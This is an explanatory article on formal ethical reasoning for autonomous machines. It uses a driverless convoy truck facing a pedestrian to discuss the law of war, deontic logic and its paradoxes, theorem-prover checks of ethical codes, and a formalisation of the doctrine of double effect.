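# Formal Ethical Reasoning for Autonomous Machines in Military Logistics and on Civilian Roads

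## What a driverless supply vehicle may have to decide

Researchers in formal machine ethics, a branch of artificial intelligence, write ethical rules in a logical language and build programs, called formal ethical reasoners, that derive from those rules whether an action is required, permitted or forbidden. Since about 2005 they have tried to fit such programs to military machines, and some of the work has moved to civilian vehicles. Public debate has centred on armed robots, but armies also want driverless vehicles to carry fuel, ammunition and wounded soldiers, and an unarmed truck can still kill someone or leave someone to die. These vehicles are usually called unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), a term that covers any land vehicle without a crew, whether it drives itself or has a remote driver.

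### The convoy case

*Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a convoy taking supplies north from Kuwait to forward bases in Iraq. Each segment of the convoy is led by a truck with a human driver and a small crew, followed by four or five driverless trucks. Before departure the commander, who rides in the lead vehicle, tells the crews to keep 25 metres between crews and to watch for civilian vehicles or pedestrians that cut into the column. Insurgents active along the route cut into a convoy, cause an accident that halts it, and then ambush it, killing as many people as they can. The convoy should therefore stop only in an emergency.

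In a small town, a young man steps into the street between the trucks. He may be starting an ambush or just trying to cross the road. The vehicle has a couple of seconds to stop or drive on.

St Amant and colleagues then described one possible outcome as a sequence of eight events. The man steps out ahead of a driverless truck, which they label V0. The truck detects him, strikes him and brakes to a halt. It reports the collision to the lead driver, the other trucks and the commander, detects no gunfire or explosions, and sends a summary of the situation. The driver goes back to help. They wanted to trace responsibility to the people behind the machine, so they did not ask whether V0 did the right thing. Because the truck stops only after hitting the man, he is hurt and the convoy still risks an ambush. The sequence also includes no decision after the truck detects the man and before it strikes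 him, which is when a formal ethical reasoner would have to choose what the truck does.

The size of the gap depends mostly on speed, which the scenario does not specify. Suppose the trucks are 25 metres apart, V0 needs half a second to react, and a loaded truck can slow by 5 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, V0 needs about 26 metres to stop, slightly more than the 25 metres it has at most, when the man appears at the far end of the space. At 30 km/h, it needs about 11 metres. Whoever sets the convoy's speed through the town therefore largely determines in advance whether V0 can stop in time.

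Stopping and driving on are also not the only possibilities. Each option carries its own risk and calls for its own information.

| Option | What may go wrong | What the truck's software would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to a halt | The trucks behind stop too, perhaps inside an ambush | Stopping distance; whether the man is a decoy |
| Slow down | The truck may still hit him, and the convoy becomes an easier target | His speed and direction; how far the trucks behind can slow safely |
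| Swerve | The truck may hit bystanders, overturn or run onto a roadside bomb | Free space on both sides, and who is in it; the load's effect on stability |
| Warn with horn or lights | He may not notice, or may mean to stay | Whether he has seen the truck; how much time remains |
| Drive on | He dies or suffers injury | Whether he will clear the road; whether he is hostile |

The software can combine some of these actions, and sounding the horn while braking has no added drawback. Most of the entries in the last column are physical quantities that cameras and laser sensors can estimate with some error, but hostility is not. For two seconds a decoy and a careless pedestrian may look exactly alike, and a shorter stopping distance would not help the software tell them apart.

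### Harm and help without a weapon

Early work on military robot ethics deliberately left out vehicles like this. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, concentrated on armed machines, on the grounds that their use is inherently about life and death, "both intended and unintended". It set aside other robots, including one designed to carry injured soldiers out of combat. But a supply truck can also cause unintended deaths. It weighs many tonnes and moves among civilians, and the crews around it may die if it stops in the wrong place.

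A truck that passes an injured person can also help, since it has a radio, cameras and perhaps room on the cargo bed. Ukrainian units already use ground robots this way. On 25 April 2026, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026), a Ukrainian unit sent one to fetch a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of contested ground near Lyman, where Russian drones had made a conventional evacuation impossible. A blanket on the robot was painted with the words "Grandma, get on!" The same unit uses such vehicles to haul ammunition and evacuate the wounded, so diverting one to a stranger makes it unavailable for supplying or rescuing others. In this case, soldiers decided to accept that tradeoff.

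### What ground robots do now

Most of the current evidence comes from Ukraine. Its ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and the vast majority were simple supply runs, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The figure comes from a system that awards units points for successful missions, so it is a poor guide to failures, which are common. The vehicles are slow and mostly cross open terrain, and a platoon commander quoted in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* spoke of three or four destroyed in a week. The defence ministry still contracted 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for 2025, and the minister aims to move all frontline supplies by robot, according to Defense News.

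Drones overhead are the reason for using robots to evacuate the wounded. Ukraine's chief military surgeon told Euromaidan Press, in *The death of the golden hour* (2025), that evacuating a wounded soldier in any armoured vehicle had become "practically impossible". That can be true only of the stretch nearest the enemy, because robots perform at most 0.3% of medical evacuations at the front. Most of the wounded still leave on foot or in armoured vehicles, cars, quad bikes and motorcycles, as the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ reported in *Україна першою у світі вивела на фронт робота під керуванням ШІ* (2026). Robots seem to matter most where nothing else gets through. The Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset, in *Hurja evakuointi robotilla, ajoi 64 kilometriä taisteluiden keskellä*, described a soldier who had lain wounded in enemy-held territory for 33 days. Six attempts to fetch him had failed, and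 six robots had been lost. The seventh robot hit a mine on the way out, drove 37 of its 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel, and brought him back under an armoured cover that withstood a drone attack. A military intelligence unit, quoted by London Business News in *The machines taking the bullets*, claimed that its robots rescued 45 soldiers and delivered more than 41 tonnes over the summer of 2026, but did not disclose how many vehicles or journeys that took. Some wounded soldiers refuse to be evacuated by robot, the platoon commander told UNIAN.

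A person drives the vehicle in nearly all of these cases. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) and *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) both describe Ukraine's land drones as remotely controlled vehicles. Soldiers had chosen to send the machine that the woman near Lyman met.

That has begun to change. In autumn 2026 the "Lava" regiment of Ukraine's National Guard sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route in combat conditions, 93% of which it covered without operator control. A vehicle had first scanned the route with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional model. The robot navigated by that model and used its cameras to pick out the road and obstacles, while an operator could adjust the route and set speeds for each section. The operator drove 1.4 kilometres, according to the regiment's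 figures in Censor.NET's report *93% of route without operator*, although several outlets reported the trip as free of human intervention. These figures cover a single trip and come from the regiment that ran it.

Evacuation is a likely next use for these vehicles. The commander of the regiment's robots expects operators to turn from drivers into dispatchers, each watching several vehicles at once and stepping in when necessary. If he is right, each vehicle will get less human attention, and a dispatcher with five screens will rarely be looking at the right one when someone steps into the road.

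US forces used robots earlier and for other tasks. By 2007 they had deployed more than 5,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan, which had neutralised about 10,000 improvised bombs, according to press reports that Lin and colleagues collected. Congress had also set a target of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that other armed forces would almost certainly find many uses for the kind of machine Ukraine uses, even if NATO does not end up fighting as Ukraine does.

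### The law of war and the commander's orders

The law of war, the treaties and custom that govern conduct in armed conflict, applies to the truck whether a person or a machine drives it. Four of its principles are relevant here.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. A person whose status is in doubt, such as the young man in the road, counts as a civilian under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified.

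*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the incidental harm to civilians that the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage he anticipates. The law provides no common unit for comparing the harm with the advantage.

*Precautions* are feasible steps that reduce the danger to civilians. In its handbook on military operations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tells commanders to consider both proportionality and precaution when they plan an attack. For a convoy, precautions might include a lower speed in towns, a loud horn, or a route that avoids the market.

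*Care of the wounded* applies to friends, enemies and civilians. It appears as Article 10, "Protection and care", in Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*. Once V0 has struck the man and he is lying in the road, he counts as wounded, whatever his status was before.

Proportionality and much of the law on precautions concern attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A truck that fails to stop for a pedestrian is hardly carrying out an attack, but one whose software keeps going because the man may be an insurgent arguably is. The Protocol's more general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations covers both cases. St Amant and colleagues' summary of the law lists military necessity, proportionality and the ban on unnecessary suffering, but omits distinction, the principle the truck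 would have to apply first.

The rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when soldiers may use force or accept risk. They rank below the law, so they may be stricter than it but cannot authorise what it forbids. They also change. The US Army's *Soldier's Guide* (2004), a field manual, notes that conditions differ between areas of operations and shift within them. A rule written into a truck's software may therefore be wrong a few months later or in another area.

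### Four tests for a soldier

The same manual contains a procedure for cases in which values or orders collide, and St Amant and colleagues took it as their model of how soldiers decide. The soldier defines the problem, identifies the relevant rules and values, and develops possible courses of action. Each course of action then has to pass four tests:

- **Rules.** Does it break a law, regulation or order? Torturing a prisoner might save lives, but the law of war prohibits it absolutely, so the option falls.
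- **Effects.** Do the foreseeable bad effects outweigh the good ones? Racing a train to a level crossing saves a little time and risks death.
- **Circumstances.** Does the situation favour one of the conflicting values? A soldier whose friend is absent from formation owes the unit the truth more than he owes the friend a cover story.
- **"Gut check."** Does it feel right, and does it uphold Army values? The manual's example is a traffic accident where others have already stopped. Another vehicle may add to the congestion, but making sure that someone cares for the injured strengthens duty and honour.

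If several options pass, the soldier chooses the one that fits the tests best. The manual assumes that at least one will pass and gives no instructions for when none does.

Its worked example resembles the convoy case. Two days after a suicide car bomber killed four soldiers at one checkpoint, soldiers at another see a large civilian vehicle approaching fast. The rules of engagement allow deadly force against an apparent suicide bomber. The soldiers' options are to do nothing, call for instructions, disable or destroy the vehicle, or block it with an armoured vehicle. The commander orders a warning shot, then shots into the radiator, and finally orders the platoon to stop the vehicle, which it does with 25 mm guns. The vehicle turns out to contain no explosives, and many of the civilians inside are dead or wounded.

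The soldiers broke no rule, but they were wrong about a fact that V0 also lacks. They had time for two warnings, and V0 would not. The US Army concludes that the thinking has to be done during preparation, before the moment of decision, which suits machines fairly well. It also warns that ethical reasoning is "not a science", although its procedure may suggest otherwise, and this makes the reasoning harder to program. The rules test seems suited to logic. Judging effects requires prediction and some way of weighing outcomes, and judging circumstances requires an order of priority among rules. A machine has no obvious substitute for the gut check.

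The procedure is also not settled doctrine. The 2015 *Soldier's Guide*, which replaced the manual three years before the convoy case appeared, lists sections on the Army Ethic and Army Values in its contents but none on the ethical reasoning process. The Army revised the guide again in September 2025, as Sturdivant (2025) announced in *Revised Edition of TC 7-21.13, The Soldier's Guide, Now Available*. The four tests are still a useful description of what a soldier might weigh.

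### Must, may and must not

Before a program can use any of this, somebody has to restate it as obligations (what an agent must do), prohibitions (what it must not do) and permissions (what it may do). Each can be defined in terms of the others. Forbidding an action means obliging the agent not to take it, and an action is permitted when the agent has no obligation to refrain from it. If O stands for "it is obligatory that", then "stopping is forbidden" becomes O(not stop), and "stopping is permitted" becomes not-O(not stop). Deontic logic is the study of how such statements combine.

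The exercise reveals problems that a human driver would overlook. An order to stop only in an emergency forbids stopping at other times, but in an emergency it merely lifts that prohibition. A person understands that they should also stop if they must, but a program following the literal order would be permitted to brake without being required to. The obligation has to come from another rule, such as the duty of constant care.

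The word "emergency" in the order is also ambiguous. If a man in the road counts as an emergency, insurgents can stop the truck whenever they like by sending someone into the street. If he does not, the order requires the truck to keep going even if it runs him down. When there is no room to swerve, a truck that must neither stop nor hit a civilian has no permitted action left. A lawyer would say that the law outranks the order, but the program must include that ranking explicitly.

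Most people also judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it. V0 causes harm if it runs the man over. If it stops and insurgents then kill the crew, the insurgents have done the killing, although the stop gave them the chance. If V0 drives past a man whom another vehicle has injured, it fails to help him. The distinction is harder to program than it sounds, because a moving truck can run someone over without any new command to the brakes or steering. A program that equated "causing" with "issuing a command" would wrongly classify this as failing to prevent harm.

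### Following limits and reasoning about them

Engineers can make a machine respect ethical limits without giving it any ability to reason about ethics. A speed governor and an automatic brake that fires whenever a sensor detects a person ahead both carry out moral decisions their designers already made. A formal ethical reasoner keeps its rules as explicit statements and applies them to facts about the situation, so the same rules can yield different verdicts on different roads. This does not make it a moral agent. St Amant and colleagues point out that a robot could make an informed choice between options with moral weight and still not care about the outcome.

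Lin and colleagues argued that, for the foreseeable future, engineers need not build a truly ethical robot, only one that complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement or acts ethically in the specific situations it will meet. They conceded that compliance might be less simple than it first appears, and the convoy case shows why. Insurgents could halt the column by stepping in front of a truck whose only limit is "brake for people", but a truck whose only limit is "do not stop" would kill a man who was just crossing the road. To avoid both outcomes, the software has to consider the order, its exception and the law together, and work out which of them applies to the person in front of it.

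## Proving that an action is permitted

A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute made the most demanding proposal for weighing an order, its exceptions and the law together. They argued that a robot should perform only actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello presented an early version in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (2005), in a symposium volume of AAAI, the American association for AI research. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) set out the whole method, with some funding from the US Air Force.

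Their main argument was that a proof gives people more reason to trust a robot than testing does. A robot that passes a thousand tests may still fail in the next case, while a proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. The proof also leaves a record that a person can read afterwards, which matters if the robot has hurt someone.

### From a code to a verdict

The method has five steps, which are easier to follow with the convoy in mind.

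1. People choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues took no side between moral theories and allowed mixtures, such as a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and an absolute one for mercy killing. For the convoy, the code would combine the law of war with the commander's orders.
2. Logicians translate the code into formulas.
3. Engineers describe the world in the same language. Some formulas state general truths, for example about the order of moments in time. Others describe the particular place, such as a hospital's floor plan or a convoy's spacing and stopping distances.
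4. A theorem prover searches for a proof that the proposed action is permissible. The group wanted proofs in natural deduction, a style close to the way mathematicians argue, because human overseers have to be able to follow them.
5. The robot acts if the prover finds a proof. If the prover cannot settle the matter, the robot suspends its behaviour while people work out the answer with an interactive version of the same tools.

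The robot must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, as far as conflicts between duties allow. Without this second requirement, a truck that never moved would satisfy the method.

The fifth step suits a hospital better than a road. A robot holding a syringe can wait for a human, but a truck that suspends its behaviour is still moving. Whoever programmed the truck's default has already decided whether it brakes or rolls on while people think, and therefore what happens to the man in the road.

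Bringsjord and colleagues also accepted that their method cannot work if humans cannot formulate a code for the robot. They strongly recommended against building robots for life-or-death situations in which nobody can state the governing principles in plain language. This poses a problem for the US Army's four tests, because the last one relies on a gut feeling.

### Standard deontic logic

The simplest logic for the job is standard deontic logic. It takes ordinary propositional logic, with its "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", and adds the operator O, which also serves for prohibition, O(not p), and permission, not-O(not p). Two axioms govern O:

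- **Distribution:** O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- **No conflict:** O(p) → not-O(not p). If p ought to be, then it is not the case that its opposite ought to be.

There are also two rules of inference. The program may conclude q from p and "if p then q". It may also conclude O(p) if it can prove p from logic alone. Logic alone cannot prove that a particular truck is speeding, so the second rule does not let the program conclude from that fact that the truck has a duty to speed.

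Logicians usually interpret this using possible worlds. O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning one in which all duties are met. The no-conflict axiom guarantees that at least one such world exists.

A proof that an action is permitted can be very short. Suppose the truck has injured someone. It ought to help the person, O(help), and it ought to be that if the truck helps, it stops, O(help → stop). O(stop) follows by distribution. The no-conflict axiom then gives not-O(not stop), which means the truck is not obliged to keep going, so stopping is permitted.

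Without premises like these, the program can prove that the truck has at least one permitted option, but not which one. This is because the no-conflict axiom implies only that stopping is permitted or not stopping is permitted. Human law mostly allows whatever it does not forbid, so a robot that must prove each of its actions is permitted needs a much fuller code than a human driver does.

Standard deontic logic also doesn't represent agents. O(the man receives help) doesn't specify whether the truck, its commander or a passer-by has to provide the help. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a richer logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "this agent sees to it that p" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that p".

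### Two robots in a hospital

The worked example is set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could switch off the life support, which would provide organs for five people who will otherwise die. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

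The four candidate codes are J, J\*, O and O\* (the code O is unrelated to the operator O). J is a harsh utilitarian code, and J\* extends it to the second robot. O is closer to common sense, and O\* extends it to the first robot. The four possible outcomes are ranked from (+!!), in which both patients get proper care, down through (−) and (−!) to (−!!), in which one patient dies and the other suffers.

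| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty | Outcome if both robots do their duty | Is (+!!) provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Switch off life support | None stated | (−!) or (−!!) | No |
| J\* | Switch off life support | Delay the drug | (−!!) | No |
| O | None stated | Do not delay the drug | (+!!) or (−!) | No |
| O\* | Keep life support on | Do not delay the drug | (+!!) | Yes |

Only O\* guarantees the best outcome. Code O permits that outcome but does not forbid R1 from killing its patient, which shows that a humane code can fail by leaving something out.

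Anyone can check the result by hand. O\* requires both robots to avoid the two bad actions, and the ranking defines the best outcome as the one in which neither occurs. The proof therefore shows that the code agrees with a ranking people had already supplied. It also assumes that the robots meet their strictest obligations, so it cannot show that they will.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, repeated the example with Hyper, a general-purpose theorem prover. They judged that Horty's logic was not essentially different from standard deontic logic for this purpose, so they used standard deontic logic, which is simpler. They then translated it into a description logic, a language for defining and classifying concepts, and from there into clauses that Hyper accepts. To test O\*, they assumed that O\* was in force and that something other than the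 best outcome was permitted. Hyper derived a contradiction, so O\* rules out every outcome except the best one. Hyper derived no contradiction when they ran the same test on the other three codes.

Hyper took 0.048 seconds for the proof alone and 2.596 seconds including part of the translation. Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics, took 2.548 seconds. The group published the hospital proof separately as *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015).

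Strictly speaking, Hyper proved that the best outcome *ought* to happen under O\*, not that it will. The test covers only worlds in which everyone obeys the rules, but the patients need that outcome in the actual world, where robots and nurses make mistakes.

### When the truck has already hit the man

Bringsjord and colleagues saw this as the first threat to their method. Their two requirements tell a robot how to avoid wrongdoing and make no provision for what it should do once somebody has done wrong. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm had shown how badly standard deontic logic handles such cases. The convoy case supplies an example, since V0 does hit the man and then brake:

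1. The truck ought not to hit the man.
2. It ought to be that, if the truck does not hit him, it does not stop. (This is the convoy's order to keep moving.)
3. If the truck hits him, it ought to stop. (This is the duty to care for the wounded.)
4. The truck hits him.

Most people would find nothing contradictory in these four sentences. The obvious translation into standard deontic logic produces a contradiction in five more lines.

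| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(not hit) | Premise |
| 2 | O(not hit → not stop) | Premise |
| 3 | hit → O(stop) | Premise |
| 4 | hit | Premise |
| 5 | O(not hit) → O(not stop) | From 2, by distribution |
| 6 | O(not stop) | From 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(stop) | From 3 and 4 |
| 8 | not-O(not stop) | From 7, by the no-conflict axiom |
| 9 | Contradiction | 6 and 8 |

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If an accident introduces a contradiction into the reasoning of a truck that may perform only provably permissible actions, the truck can prove that every action is permissible, including driving over another person. The safeguard therefore fails just after an accident, when it is most needed.

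Lines 1 and 2 together yield O(not stop) even before the collision, however close the man is. If braking is the only way to miss him, the truck cannot meet both its duty not to hit him and its duty not to brake.

Rewriting the sentences helps only partly. Furbach and colleagues used Hyper to check three versions of the same puzzle, with a thief who ought not to steal but ought to be punished if he does. The version that matches the table above was inconsistent. The other two were consistent, but each contained a redundant line. For the truck, one of these changes line 3 to O(hit → stop). This follows from line 1, but so does O(hit → accelerate), because no ideal world contains a collision. The program also cannot derive a duty to stop from O(hit → stop) and the fact of the collision.

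The other version changes line 2 to "not hit → O(not stop)". Once the truck has hit the man, this is true only because its condition is false, and "if the truck has not hit him, it ought to explode" is true for the same reason. Furbach and colleagues preferred this version, and it is probably the best simple repair for a truck. It gives the right duty whether or not the truck has hit the man. But the order to keep moving no longer connects the two situations, and an engineer checking a large rulebook would want that connection.

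### Repairing the logic

Conditional obligation is the best-developed repair. Instead of putting "if" inside or outside O, it uses a two-place operator: O(q/p) means that q ought to be, given p. The program ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds in which p holds. One plausible ranking for the truck, from best to worst, would be:

1. It misses the man and keeps moving.
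2. It misses him and stops.
3. It hits him and stops to help.
4. It hits him and drives on.

All four sentences are now true together. The best world overall contains no collision. The best world without a collision is one in which the truck keeps moving, so O(not stop/not hit) holds. The best world with a collision is the third, so O(stop/hit) also holds. The contradiction disappears because a duty that applies in general may no longer apply when new facts rule out some of the worlds.

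The ranking also gives the right result for the moment before the collision. If the truck can miss the man only by braking, the first world is no longer possible. The second is the best of the three that remain, so the truck ought to brake.

The program still has to use the right condition. O(not stop) remains true if the program ignores the collision, so it must look for the duty that applies given everything it knows. People also have to supply the ranking. If someone ranked the fourth world above the second, the truck would run over pedestrians, and its proof would be equally valid.

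A different approach makes the rules defeasible, so a rule's conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. For example, "stop for a casualty you have caused" would override the default "do not stop". This resembles how lawyers read orders, but people have to write down which rule overrides which.

Input/output logic changes the approach more radically by treating norms as pairs of a condition and a duty. The program finds the conditions that the facts satisfy and collects the corresponding duties. After the collision, the simplest version yields a duty not to have hit the man, which the truck has already broken, and a duty to stop. It yields no duty to keep moving, because the program does not treat the duty not to hit the man as the fact that the truck missed him. *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* drops the special operator and defines an obligation as whatever is true in all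 the best ways of satisfying a set of goals, an idea similar to the ranking above.

Logicians can also represent time and agency, so that a duty to keep moving at one moment can give way to a duty to stop at the next. The Rensselaer group's deontic cognitive event calculus does this by giving each obligation an agent, a time and a condition.

### Comparing logics with LogiKEy

Engineers need a way to compare the many available repairs before choosing one. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a workbench for this purpose. It has three layers: a deontic logic, a set of ethical or legal rules written in that logic, and an application that uses the rules. If a test on one layer goes badly, the user can change the layers beneath it, including the logic.

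LogiKEy defines the operators of every logic in one expressive language, classical higher-order logic, for which good theorem provers already exist. Writing a new prover for each logic would take far too long. The definition of O(q/p), for instance, restates the rule about the best worlds. The complete definition of one conditional logic, Åqvist's system E, takes about 30 lines. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it, but the team found that this often did not matter in practice.

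Their data-protection example has the same structure as the truck example. The European Union's data protection law requires a company to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data it has processed unlawfully. A contract with the customer requires the company to keep data it has processed lawfully. The company then processes some data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, a prover found the contradiction within milliseconds. Other runs proved that the company must erase the data, that it must keep the data, and that it has a duty to "kill Mary", an arbitrary conclusion the team had added as a test. In system E, a program called Nitpick searched for a situation in which all the given statements are true and found one, so the rules were consistent. It also found a situation in which the rules held and nobody had a duty to kill Mary.

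Benzmüller and Fuenmayor also used the workbench to check the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being. The provers confirmed the derivation and helped to fix some minor problems in it. The tools did less well with a logic of agency and time, because it requires infinitely many worlds and the model finders search only finite models. This is a limitation for vehicles, which need to reason about both agency and time.

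Benzmüller and colleagues expected the search for the most suitable deontic logic to remain open for some time, which is a reason to keep the logic replaceable, as they do. "Provably permissible" has no fixed meaning until someone has chosen a logic, because a prover can derive a duty in one logic and refute it in another from what are meant to be the same rules.

### Beneath all other software

Even a good reasoner is of little use if other software can bypass it. In LogiKEy's design, the reasoner checks an ordinary planner's actions before the machine carries them out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argued that such a check has to sit lower, in a layer between all the robot's higher-level software and its sensors and motors. They called this layer an ethical substrate.

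Their first reason is that even if NATO puts excellent ethical controls on its robots as an ordinary program, terrorists who steal a robot can delete the program and keep the robot. Their second reason is that modules that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, which is probably more relevant to an army that buys components from many suppliers.

In one example, a care robot looks after a poor patient. One module obliges the robot to meet the patient's needs. Another contains the information that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. According to the robot's knowledge base, meeting this need requires giving the patient money, which the robot must first have, and the only remaining way to get it is to sell drugs, which is illegal. The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes when the robot checks it separately. When the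 substrate combines everything, the theorem prover SNARK finds the contradiction, and the robot can reject the new module or look for the smallest change that restores consistency.

The theft argument is weaker than it looks, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord stipulated that nobody could strip out the substrate. A thief with the robot on a workbench may be able to replace its operating system or its computer. Putting the controls lower down makes this harder, but preventing it is a problem for hardware security that logic does not address. The argument about modules holds up better, provided that each module comes with an accurate description of the information it has and requires, since an inaccurate description would make the proof wrong. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allowed a module to be a neural network, or even to work by throwing darts, as long as it had such a description.

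The choice of logic matters here too. The paper uses standard deontic logic for illustration and acknowledges its problems. A substrate that relied on it would report the convoy's reasonable rules as faulty once V0 had hit the man.

Their own system did not yet meet the requirement. It ran alongside an existing robot architecture, which used it only when a situation seemed ethically charged, so it would never check any other action. They considered this acceptable for military robots until someone gave them control of the operating system.

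*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a university lecture (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019), repeated the idea of a substrate that nobody can remove or modify. It also covered what philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will, in which a robot believes it ought to do one thing but does another because a conflicting desire overrides that belief. The hospital proof had assumed that this does not happen. In a robot, akrasia would be an engineering fault, and a check just above the motors is a natural place to catch it.

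The group's later paper, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), considers an artificial agent that has to solve an ethical problem using reports from several other agents, which may contradict one another. A convoy would often face this problem. If one truck's camera detects a man in the road and the next truck's does not, a classical prover that accepts both reports can again prove anything, so the system has to choose which report to accept before the ethical reasoning starts.

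In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues predicted that libraries for computational ethics would become as routine as other software libraries. Twenty years later, the worked proofs in this line of research still concern a hospital, a drug sale and a company's data.

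## When harm as a side effect is permitted

Stopping V0 may kill its convoy's crews and driving on may kill the man, so a code that forbids every action that might kill someone leaves the truck no permitted option. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle for such cases, permits some actions that do serious harm, as long as the harm is a side effect of pursuing something good.

Thomas Aquinas gets the credit for the idea. He argued that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a modern version with four clauses, all of which must hold:

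1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one.

Another traditional version adds that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The philosopher Michael Walzer went further and argued that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce that harm.

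Most discussions start from a pair of trolley cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. In the first case, a bystander can turn a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, he can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. Most people accept turning the switch and reject pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. The doctrine's third clause explains the difference. In the first case, the five would survive even if the side track were empty, whereas in the second, the trolley stops only because it hits the man. But Judith Thomson, whose articles made the pair famous, later argued that the bystander should not turn the switch.

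The military version compares two bombers whose bombs kill equal numbers of civilians. One wants the deaths, to break the enemy's morale. The other wants to destroy a military target and merely foresees the deaths. The doctrine condemns the first and may permit the second.

### Events, beliefs and intentions in one logic

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns these clauses into conditions that a theorem prover can check. It expresses them in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) because the doctrine combines causes, intentions and prohibitions, and most logics cover only one of these. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

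The lower layer of the calculus describes what happens. A fluent is a property that can change, such as "the truck is moving". *Holds(f, t)* means that fluent f is true at time t, and *happens(e, t)* means that event e occurs at time t. Events start and end fluents. Braking, for example, ends "moving" and starts "stopped". A fluent persists until an event ends it.

In the upper layer, which describes agents, B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t, and K, D and I work the same way for knowledge, desire and intention. Obligation also takes a condition, so O(a, t, φ, χ) means that if φ is the case, a ought to bring about χ. By one rule of inference, if an agent believes it is in situation φ, believes that φ obliges it to do χ, and does in fact have that obligation, the program infers that the agent intends χ.

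Beliefs and intentions need their own operators because ordinary logic lets a program swap two names for the same thing. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, the program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent both knows and does not know that Moe is the killer. The group's prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each statement about knowledge or intention with an opaque symbol before it calls an ordinary prover, so the ordinary prover can't swap the names inside the statement.

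### The conditions as formulas

In the formulas below, Γ is all the program's information about the world, σ is the situation, and α is the action that agent a might take at time t. Γ ⊢ X means the program can prove X from Γ, and Γ ⊬ X means it cannot. The function μ(f, y) gives the value of fluent f at time y, H is the program's time horizon, and γ is the smallest acceptable margin of benefit. Start and End are the fluents that the action starts and ends. The published formulas for F1 and the means test do not match the text around them, so the versions here follow the text.

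- **F1, no prohibition:** Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). The program cannot prove that the agent ought to refrain from the action.
- **F2, enough benefit:** Γ ⊢ Σ [Σ μ(f, y) for f in Start − Σ μ(f, y) for f in End] > γ, where the outer sum runs over y from t + 1 to H. The value of what the action starts, minus the value of what it ends, exceeds the margin.
- **F3a, good intention:** Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some good fluent g in Start, or Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬Holds(b, y)) for some bad fluent b in End. The agent intends at least one good effect, and that effect alone must be enough to satisfy F2.
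- **F3b, no bad intention:** Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad fluent b in Start, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(g, y)) for every good fluent g in End. The program cannot prove that the agent intends any of the harm.
- **F4, harm not a means:** Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every bad fluent b and good fluent g. The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to", and three similar formulas cover effects that consist in something ceasing to be true.

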